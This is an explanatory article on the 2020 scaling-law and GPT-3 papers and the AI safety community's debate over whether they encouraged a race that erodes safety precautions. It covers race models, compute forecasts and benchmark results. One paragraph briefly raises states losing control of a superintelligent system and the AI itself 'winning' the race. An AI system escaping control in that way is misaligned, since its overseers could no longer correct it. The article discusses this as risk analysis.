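# GPT-3, Scaling Laws and the AI Race: The Debate in the AI Safety Community

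## What did OpenAI publish in 2020?

In January and May 2020, OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, published two papers on language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. Its researchers had found that these models improve smoothly and predictably as developers enlarge them and train them on more text with more computing power. The finding, now common knowledge in the field, started an argument among people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI over whether such results, and the systems that followed from them, would bring those dangers closer.

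OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits everyone. Definitions of AGI differ, but here it means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

The argument took place mostly within the AI safety community, a loose set of researchers, forum writers, funders and laboratory staff who work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Much of the community's debate happens in public on three linked websites: LessWrong, a general forum on reasoning and AI; the Alignment Forum, its more technical offshoot; and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people also discuss how to spend charitable money. Some of the community's terms recur throughout the dispute. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or AI of comparable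 effect, will arrive. A race is competition in which companies or states developing AI give up caution for speed because they fear being overtaken. An overhang is a gap between what existing resources allow and what anyone has built, and someone could close it suddenly.

### The scaling laws of January 2020

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters are the numbers in the network that training repeatedly adjusts so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The loss measures the model's remaining error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. A loss of 2 means that the right token got a probability of about 13.5% on (geometric) average. A loss of zero would require predicting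 every token with certainty, which no model can do because language is not fully predictable. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues studied which of these quantities determine the loss, and by how much. They trained many Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all modern language models, on 20.3 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode vocabulary and word position. The training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the shape of the network, the length of the passages and the number of tokens in each training step.

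Shape turned out to matter very little. With the number of parameters held fixed, the ratio of the network's width to its depth could change by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and for each of them, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

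*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *C* the training compute, assuming the developer uses it as efficiently as possible. The constants in the numerators depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. A formula like this, which predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute, is called a scaling law.

Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A model with a loss of 2 would drop to 1.78, and the average probability it gives to the right token would rise from 13.5% to nearly 17%. Another 11% cut requires another tenfold increase in compute, and halving the loss would take 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute. The returns diminish steeply, but they were predictable. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and a developer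 could estimate how much loss a bigger budget would remove before spending it.

Kaplan and colleagues calculated that for each tenfold increase in compute, the best model is about five times larger but needs only about twice as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. The practical lesson in 2020 was to build much larger models. Researchers at DeepMind, a rival laboratory, revised the proportions in favour of data in 2022.

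It was less certain how far these trends would continue. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the range they tested, but showed that the trends had to bend eventually. If data grow much more slowly than compute, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP) and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. There was also no theory to explain why the exponents had the values they did. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law and hoped that someone would find a theory beneath them, as statistical mechanics lies beneath the gas law. Six years later, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*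 that no existing theory predicted the exponents for any modern language model. They proposed one, but it covers only the case where data are the limit. In 2020, then, the reason to expect the trends to continue was that they had continued so far. That was decent evidence, but it left real doubt about whether the next, much larger model would follow them.

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) reported that test. The model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before, had 1.5 billion, and the largest earlier dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) had 17 billion. GPT-3's design was almost the same as GPT-2's. The team trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia.

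The training compute follows from a rule of thumb that both papers use. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which makes four more. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D = 6 \times (174.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

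Training GPT-3, which had 174.6 billion parameters, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, against a few tens for GPT-2. That was within a factor of about three of the point by which Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to fail. But Brown and colleagues found that the loss kept following the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would show continued gains, and with using the scaling laws to decide how large to make the model and how much data to give it.

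The title "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" refers to a way of getting a model to do a task without changing its parameters. The usual method in 2020 was fine-tuning, which changes the parameters by training the model further on thousands of worked examples. In few-shot learning, the user puts a few examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text that the model reads, followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern. To get a translation, one might type several English sentences, each with its French version, and then an English sentence alone. One-shot learning allows a single example, and zero-shot learning only an instruction. GPT-2 had shown slight signs of this ability, and in GPT-3 it became useful. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did.

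How well GPT-3 performed depended heavily on the test. The table compares its few-shot scores with those of the best earlier system on each test, as Brown and colleagues report them.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage that needs long context | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | Answers to factual questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
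| SuperGLUE | A mixed set of language tasks (average score) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| RACE-h | Answers to high-school reading comprehension questions | 46.8% | 90.0% |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

The LAMBADA result bore directly on whether scale was worth pursuing. Other researchers had noted that doubling model size had recently improved results on that test by only 1.5%, and had argued that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was the wrong path. GPT-3 gained 18 points, much of it because a few examples made clear that the answer should be exactly one word. On TriviaQA it beat a system that could look up answers in a store of documents. People in the United States also read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 52% of the time about GPT-3's articles, compared with 50% for guessing,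 and 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately poor model.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was also weak on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and it could almost never restore a word whose letters had been reversed. The long texts it wrote repeated themselves and sometimes contradicted themselves. Brown and colleagues reported these failures and expected that scaling up pure text prediction would eventually reach its limits and need to be combined with another method, such as learning from human feedback. They also left open whether the model learned new tasks from the examples it was given or only recognised tasks it had met in training.

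A software bug left some test material in GPT-3's training data, so the model could have memorised some of the answers. Retraining would have cost too much, so the team scored the model again on only the questions that didn't overlap with the training text. Most results barely changed (LAMBADA's by less than half a percentage point), and the team put an asterisk next to the two where it suspected an effect. The questions without overlap may have happened to be easier, but the check makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the broad pattern.

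The arithmetic tests exposed the largest gap in scaling-law forecasts, which don't predict when a model will gain a particular skill. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, who had by then moved to the AI company Anthropic, re-examined GPT-3's results on three-digit addition in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full model got 80%. The loss curve shows no sign of where addition appears. Ganguli and colleagues explain that any one skill is a tiny part of what the model predicts, so it can change abruptly while the average over all text changes smoothly, much as the weather on a single day varies more than a season's average. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested in January 2020 that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes.

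Later work has reduced this uncertainty but not removed it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes some tasks that improve steadily with scale, others that level off and some that get worse. Its method extrapolates from a model's scores so far, and predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2%. That helps with abilities that somebody has already thought to measure. A developer deciding in 2020 whether to pay for a model a hundred times larger could predict its loss quite well, but its abilities much less well.

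### A quiet reception

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without a blog post or a press campaign. The lack of publicity was reportedly deliberate in part. Many readers were unimpressed. Within days, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger and enthusiastic user of GPT-2, wrote that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2", simply the same network made larger. The post, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, also appeared on LessWrong and criticized the paper in detail. One commenter disagreed with much of the post but welcomed it, and admitted to still being "hyped".

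The independent writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest case for excitement in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The title refers to the claim that making known kinds of neural network much larger is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. Branwen accepted that GPT-3 was an old design trained in a simple way, but he drew the opposite conclusion from nostalgebraist's. He argued that if such a simple method was still improving at this size, better methods and bigger budgets could bring much larger gains. He estimated that training cost around $5 million, a large sum for a university department but a very small one for a large company or a government. He also complained that the GPT-3 paper had received almost no attention.

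Interest rose when people could use the model. Over the summer OpenAI gave a limited number of outsiders online access to GPT-3, and by July their samples were drawing attention from many people who didn't read machine learning papers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, even dates the unveiling of GPT-3 to July. Participants in a workshop whose report appeared the following February, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more data, and several expected still larger models to keep improving. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled "no fanfare and much scoffing" in May, followed half a year later by a best-paper award and researchers who had supposedly seen it coming all along. He is a partisan witness,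 since a cold reception makes the few early enthusiasts look good. But nostalgebraist, who took the other side, wrote a post at the time that is consistent with Branwen's account, at least among people who read such papers closely.

Some members of the safety community had discussed the work with the researchers before it was published. Kaplan and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for discussion and comments on drafts. Brown and colleagues also thank Christiano, for early conversations about scaling language models.

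Even Branwen, who thought the results were momentous, doubted in 2020 that many organisations would change their approach to research because of them, let alone start an "arms race". Others in the community feared that they would. Anyone could now use a published curve to estimate how much a larger budget would improve a model, and they worried that companies and governments would spend heavily on ever larger models, each hurrying to avoid being overtaken. AGI would then arrive sooner, leaving the people building it less time to make it safe.

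## How could evidence that scale works start a race?

The fear is that predictable returns make a large training run a safer investment, and that rivals learn from one firm's success what to copy. As rivals spend more, the leader would have a smaller lead and less time for safety work, and AGI would arrive sooner. Each step is plausible, but some are better supported than others, and each effect could be strong or weak. For instance, a developer could attract imitators and still keep a comfortable lead.

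### The worry before GPT-3

People concerned about AI risk feared a race years before scaling laws became a worry. In his LessWrong post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Ben Hoffman argued that before OpenAI existed, DeepMind was so far ahead that it could stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous. OpenAI's founders were worried about that danger, he wrote, and had responded by creating a credible close competitor. He also argued that by publishing its research, OpenAI would help other organisations catch up, including some that cared less about safety.

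Hoffman described the race as a spiral of suspicion that can happen even if neither team is reckless or greedy. A team that fears its rival will release a dangerous system first may skip some safety steps to finish first. The rival trusts itself more than it trusts the hurried team, so it hurries too and releases a system it thinks is probably safe.

Hoffman's argument depended on a "fast takeoff", in which an AI passes some threshold and then improves itself faster than people can respond. If progress stayed gradual, he thought, there might be plenty of time to correct mistakes. His argument also depended on OpenAI and DeepMind working on something relevant to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought they probably weren't, in which case, he wrote, OpenAI did harm by drawing money and attention away from research on the long-run problem. One commenter, who had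 worked at a machine learning start-up, replied that the models of the day still struggled with reading comprehension and dialogue, and that nobody at the start-up could imagine how solving such problems would suddenly produce a general superintelligence.

Scaling results bear directly on that second condition. If a plain text predictor keeps gaining abilities as it grows, it becomes harder to dismiss the leading laboratories' work as irrelevant to AGI, and the part of Hoffman's argument that he thought less likely to apply becomes the relevant part. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, similarly wrote that ordinary progress in specialised AI would probably increase competitive pressure without starting a "winner takes all" race. On their account, such a race needs a prize that looks transformative, and evidence for the scaling hypothesis makes the prize look larger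 and nearer.

### Why predictable returns attract money

A simple calculation shows how evidence alone can change an investment decision. The numbers are invented. A firm can spend $5 million on a training run that will earn $20 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The expected profit is the chance of success times $20 million, minus the $5 million cost:

$$0.2 \times 20 - 5 = -1 \qquad\qquad 0.8 \times 20 - 5 = +11$$

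At a 20% chance of success the firm expects to lose $1 million, and at 80% it expects to gain $11 million. It expects a profit from the run at any chance above 25%. Only the firm's confidence differs between the two cases, since the technology, the cost and the market are the same.

Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws had this effect on real developers. They say the laws moved the building of language models from trial and error closer to engineering, because a developer can work out what resources a given result needs and whether it is worth the cost. This "de-risks" large training runs, they say, and the predictable return makes the spending easier to justify inside a large institution. Scaling laws also help a developer avoid wasting a run. If a bigger model does no better than a smaller one, the team knows to look for a bug, and if a design change brings no gain at large scale,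 the team can drop it and work on scaling instead.

But a scaling law predicts a model's loss, not whether customers will pay for the model. Suppose the firm's 20% came from two estimates: a 40% chance that the larger model would predict text as well as hoped, and a 50% chance that, if it did, it would earn the $20 million. A scaling law that the firm fully trusts raises the 40% to nearly 100%, which raises the overall chance of success to about 50% and the expected profit to about $5 million. To reach 80%, the firm also needs better evidence that people will pay for the model. The January 2020 paper contained no such evidence. GPT-3's test results and the experience of its first users provided some.

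An experiment by Ganguli and colleagues shows that returns to scale can be predictable but poor. They asked language models of increasing size to guess how people would rate films, with no special training for the task. The errors shrank smoothly with size, and the largest model beat a strong baseline. But when they extended the trend, they found that a model would need about 800 trillion parameters, more than 4,500 times as many as GPT-3, to match the best specialised system. A firm that saw this trend would not invest. The argument for investment therefore depends on a trend that predicts valuable results at an affordable price.

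The case for this step rests mainly on reasoning and insiders' judgement. Several people who worked on the 2020 papers, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown, also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so they knew how at least one laboratory used scaling laws to make decisions. The 2022 paper does not examine other firms' decisions. It also lists motives for building large models that don't depend on forecasts, such as scientific curiosity, recruiting good researchers and national pride, so some of the investment might have happened without scaling laws.

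### What a rival learns

Rivals can learn from a published success that something can be done, and they may also learn how to do it. With GPT-3, knowing that it worked was unusually close to knowing how. The paper gave the sizes of the models, the amount of text and the compute, and the design was already familiar from GPT-2. A firm that believed the result already knew that the main step was to build the same thing on a larger scale.

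Following that instruction still took money and skill. Ganguli and colleagues compare GPT-3, which cost several million dollars to train, with AlexNet, an image-recognition system that was at the frontier of computing use about ten years earlier. A graduate student trained AlexNet on one desktop machine for a few thousand dollars. Training at GPT-3's scale also required specialists in running one job across many processors. If scale is the route to AGI, most university groups and small companies can't compete, and the likely rivals are wealthy firms.

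Competition also limits itself up to a point, because predictable returns attract rivals only until the expected profits are gone. Suppose the $20 million in the invented example is a fixed market that successful entrants share equally, and each firm still has an 80% chance of success, regardless of how the others do. Two firms can then each expect a profit of about $4.6 million, and three firms about $1.6 million each. A fourth would reduce the expected profit to roughly zero. This limit no longer holds if firms believe that the prize is AGI, because the expected payoff may then be so large that almost any number of entrants can justify the cost.

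Some members of the safety community have described the scaling hypothesis as a secret in the investor Peter Thiel's sense: an important truth that few people believe, even if the evidence is public. On this view, everyone who made the hypothesis more convincing, whether with a paper, a product or an impressive demonstration, did damage by drawing new competitors into the race. People who took the risks seriously should therefore have avoided making it more convincing.

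Some of the evidence that scale works was public before OpenAI's papers. Ganguli and colleagues trace the basic observation to 2017, when researchers found that machine translation and speech recognition improved smoothly as models grew. In 2019, other researchers expressed the relationship between scale and error as a formula. OpenAI's papers extended the pattern over a much wider range and then supported it with a working model of record size. They therefore did not reveal an unknown fact, but they could have led more people to believe it, and to believe it more strongly.

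This version of the worry is also hard to reconcile with blaming the papers. Some of its proponents hold that the scaling hypothesis remained a secret for more than two years after GPT-3, until ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, convinced the remaining doubters. If they are right, publishing the evidence was not enough to reveal the secret, and ChatGPT did more harm than the papers.

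### How rivals' spending shortens a lead

The scaling laws imply that outspending a rival gives a developer only a small lead in loss. With the 2020 exponent for compute, a rival with one-tenth of the leader's compute would have a loss only about 12% higher. The two models could still differ greatly in what they can do, as GPT-3's sudden jump in arithmetic showed.

A lead matters for safety mainly because of the time it gives the leader, and a lead in compute is easy to convert into time if both firms use the same methods. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader's training compute grows tenfold every two years. A rival that always uses one-tenth as much is two years behind. If the rival raises its compute to half of the leader's, the gap shrinks to about seven months, which is how long the leader's compute takes to double.

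The leader can respond by spending more. If it restores its tenfold advantage in compute, but both firms' compute now grows tenfold every year, its lead is only one year, half what it was before. Faster growth therefore both brings AGI closer and leaves the leader less time to pause.

### From a smaller lead to less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives the standard account of why this matters. In its mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer of them.

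The winner's AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a successful AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − Δ. By going just below it, the follower wins and succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which gives the follower an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting the leader is worthwhile only if

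$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e), \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

Imagine that both teams start with complete safety. If the lead is smaller than the enmity, the follower cuts its precautions to get in front, the leader cuts its own just enough to pass it again, and they go on like this until the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/*e*. There the follower has nothing to gain from another cut. The leader's safety level is thus

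$$s_{\text{top}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

which agrees with the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. Some worked values show how sensitive it is:

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |

In the second row, the follower could undercut the leader and get a payoff of just under 0.2, or hold back and get 0.4 × 0.5, which is 0.2. Halving the lead halves the leader's safety, and so does doubling the enmity. A large enough lead, or enough goodwill, removes the danger. This makes the worry about GPT-3 precise. Anything that brings a rival closer makes the leader cut its precautions, even though both teams know the risk and neither wants a disaster.

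*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) opens with a historical case of people accepting such a risk. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The calculation behind the fear was wrong, but they still worried about a catastrophe when they tested the bomb in July 1945. The United States had gone ahead partly because it feared a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

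Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Each capability is a random draw between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill decides the race and that a team gains little by skimping on safety. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for three sets of values:

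| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every column, because a weak team that doesn't know it is weak can't tell that it needs to gamble. Full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in the first column but safer in the last, where enmity is low and skill matters little. More teams generally mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a good deal. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

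### What the model leaves out

The result about information does not settle the case against publishing scaling laws, because the information in the model is about how capable each team is, not about whether AGI is feasible. The teams in the model have already entered the race and know that somebody will win it.

Armstrong and colleagues partly close this gap in a footnote. They write that real organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is, so they are in effect ignorant of their own capability. On that reading, a published scaling law moves every team from knowing nothing about its capability towards knowing it. In the first column of the table, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 33%, or to 42% if the teams can also see one another's budgets.

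Even so, the model fixes the number of teams, the value of winning and the range of capabilities. It therefore can't represent a newcomer reading a paper and deciding to compete, which is what people feared most in 2020. It also has no timeline, so it can't represent AGI arriving sooner. Later models add some of what is missing. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams' behaviour depends crucially on the time needed to reach supremacy in AI, along with the risk of setbacks and of punishment for unsafe conduct.

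Beliefs about the prize can also discourage racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the assumption usually used to justify a race between states to build superintelligence, which is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. It argues that this assumption also makes the race extremely dangerous for everyone in it, because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. States that want above all to survive would then have reason to avoid the race. An essay in TIME makes a similar point about AI in general, arguing that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, and rushing may be the losing move. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, teams still cut precautions even though disaster counts as a loss for all of them, so fear of disaster is no protection if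 each side thinks it can slightly improve its own odds.

The model also gives a reason for optimism that people worried about scaling tend to overlook. If scale decides who wins, money and hardware matter most and a team gains less by skimping on safety, which corresponds to a higher μ. With two teams, full information and an enmity of 1, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. This is reassuring only if safety work is cheap compared with the training run and causes little delay. A developer that must hold back a finished AI model for months of testing loses lead time, however large its budget.

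### Would AGI come sooner?

Larger budgets bring AGI forward only if scaling leads to AGI at all and a lack of money was holding it back. Suppose publishing evidence that scale works persuades firms to start spending heavily a year earlier than they otherwise would. AGI might come a year earlier if nothing else constrains them, but they will lose some of that year if they later have to wait for chip factories, power stations or a new idea. The counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much sooner AGI arrives than it would have without the publication, can therefore be much smaller than the visible burst of activity suggests.

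An earlier AGI and a smaller lead are also separate harms. If every developer speeds up equally, their order stays the same, but the field has fewer years to learn how to make AI safe. If a rival catches up while the leader's pace stays the same, the date of AGI may hardly change, but the leader has less time to spare at the end, when it may most need to stop and check. Some people in the community deny that an earlier start is a harm, because it might prevent a more sudden jump later.

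Developers also cannot tell how close they are to AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) contains differing views on whether the greatest risks come from the competition itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI. The scaling laws did little to reduce that ambiguity. Developers could use them to predict how far a model's loss would fall with ten times the compute, but not the level of loss at which a model would become an AGI. A cautious leader would not know when to start using its lead to slow down, and a frightened one could always suppose that its rival was close to AGI.

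### Is it an arms race?

Armstrong and colleagues wrote of an "AI arms race" between development teams, and Hoffman of an arms race between OpenAI and DeepMind. But the Future of Life Institute (2017), an AI think tank, used "arms race" for lethal autonomous weapons when it explained its principles for beneficial AI, and covered companies racing to create AI under a separate principle of "race avoidance". According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars now tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, though the competition may include a military arms race.

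The distinction matters because two countries that match each other missile for missile may both end up poorer and no safer, whereas two companies that compete over language models may produce something useful for their customers. The economic case for hurrying may also be weaker than the phrase implies. An article in Lawfare points out that AI products have few of the network effects (the advantages a product gains from having many users) that would let the first firm keep its market.

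Another objection is that the phrase can do harm even where it is accurate. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both race rhetoric and a real race, including the temptation to cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. An essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) likewise argues that the arms-race framing is powerful because it can become self-fulfilling. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers invoke a race with China to argue against regulation. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and not "saddle" developers with European-style rules.

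When people who worried about GPT-3 warn publicly that scaling will start a race, they also tell companies and governments that there is something worth racing for. Their underlying concern still stands, because firms can cut precautions for fear of being overtaken whether or not anyone calls it an arms race. Rising budgets and a growing number of competitors are not enough to show that firms have done so without evidence that they gave up precautions they would otherwise have kept.

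## What did safety researchers expect in 2020?

In the summer of 2020, nobody outside the large laboratories knew whether OpenAI's rivals would respond to GPT-3. The people in the safety community who argued most about this agreed that a much larger model was affordable, but not on whether anyone except OpenAI would pay for one, or how soon.

### A hundred times larger, within months

Andy Jones made the boldest forecast in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a LessWrong post from late July 2020. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, with "timelines measured in months". He worried that an overhang already existed and that companies had failed to exploit it only because they hadn't noticed it.

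Jones first argued that a company could quite possibly spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger than GPT-3. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and, he guessed, another $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, and he rounded the combined total to $100 billion. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology further from market. In Jones's view, executives only had to stop treating language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research" and start asking when it would turn a profit.

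Jones then estimated how much compute a billion dollars would buy. The V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, cost about $10,000 and performed about 30 trillion operations a second. One petaflop/s therefore takes about 33 chips, or $333,000 of hardware. Spread over a year of use, that comes to a little over $900 a day, which Jones rounded to $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, cost $1,000 and could reach 125 trillion operations a second using circuits designed for neural-network arithmetic. By the same calculation, its compute cost about $25 per petaflop/s-day. Jones treated that figure as a lower bound because he suspected that other bottlenecks would keep a real project from reaching it. Without such bottlenecks, he reasoned, somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

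At $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, $1 billion buys a million petaflop/s-days, or about 275 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Jones, who was working in powers of ten, put it at 1,000 times. At the floor price, $1 billion buys about 11,000 times GPT-3's compute. At either price, the largest companies could afford the hundredfold increase he predicted.

Jones also went through the limits other than money that might stop a company.

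| Possible limit | Jones's figures | His judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The scaling laws break down | Expected near 10,000 petaflop/s-days | Unsure; training on longer passages might postpone it |
| The model reads too little text at once | 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, with a cost that rises as the square of the length | Fixable, but perhaps not within months |
| Training data run out | 10 trillion tokens for 1,000 times GPT-3's compute; the world's 130 million books hold more | Unlikely to matter |
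| Too many chips to connect | 500 V100s for GPT-3, 500,000 for a model 1,000 times larger | Possibly serious; a solution might take more than months to test |
| Too few chips for sale | GPT-3's chips equalled about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales | Several hundredfold projects could use up the supply, and production would be hard to raise within months |
| Competition removes the profit | No intellectual property protection for trained models | Minor while there is so much human work to replace |
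| The model costs too much to run | 500 pages per dollar for GPT-3, $2 a page at 1,000 times the scale | Still very cheap |

He estimated data needs cautiously, assuming that they grow with the square root of compute, which gives about 10 trillion tokens for a thousandfold increase in compute. The rule from Kaplan and colleagues, about twice the data for each tenfold increase in compute, would have given only about 2.4 trillion.

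The scaling laws were a more awkward problem. A model with 100 times GPT-3's compute would use 364,000 petaflop/s-days, about 36 times the level at which Kaplan and colleagues expected the trends to fail. Jones admitted that this limit was far below what companies could afford, and wondered whether he had misunderstood something. Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that the estimate was very vague, ranging from 10,000 to a million petaflop/s-days, and that GPT-3 still followed the trend. He also suspected that GPT-3's use of longer passages of text had raised the limit.

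The supply of chips looks like the tightest of these limits. If GPT-3's chips were worth 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales for a quarter, one project 100 times larger would need a full quarter's sales, and three would need nine months' worth. Jones himself said that the length of the text, the connections between chips and the supply of chips might each take more than a few months to deal with. His figures were good evidence that a few companies could pay for such a model. They were much weaker evidence for his claim that it would come within months, and no evidence for his assumption that executives would want it.

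Jones thought the longer-term outcome depended on what a model 1,000 times larger could do. If it was plainly better than people at a wide range of paid work, investment would keep growing until the largest models took a substantial share of the world economy. Another thousandfold increase would cost about $1 trillion. He thought this was more than markets could then raise, but states might pay for it, as the United States had paid for the Apollo programme. If the model could not compete with people, he hoped growth would fall back to the slower pace of ordinary hardware improvements.

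*Are we in an AI overhang* (2020) quickly spread beyond the safety community. By 28 July readers of the technology site Slashdot were arguing about it, and one objected that there was no evidence that "hard AI" was even possible. One LessWrong commenter, by contrast, had first written "AI anxiety" in a diary on 3 June, six days after the GPT-3 paper came out, next to a link to Branwen's newsletter. Jones himself later said he had dropped everything to move into AI safety because of GPT-3, and that he knew of nobody else who had.

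### Why Branwen expected few to follow

Branwen agreed with Jones about the technology. He thought models could be 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, and those with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. But he doubted an arms race would follow, because the scaling hypothesis was so unpopular and so hard to prove before somebody acted on it.

Gwern Branwen has revised his essay many times, but he had written the sentence about an arms race by the end of October 2020, so it was a forecast made before the outcome was known. The essay began as part of his May 2020 newsletter, and he reported in *July 2020 News* (2020) that he had considerably expanded it. The sentence mentions the public interest that followed OpenAI's release of limited access to GPT-3, so he wrote it after people had begun to use the model. The blog post *Does future of AI belong to deep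 pockets* (2020) quoted it in full at the end of October.

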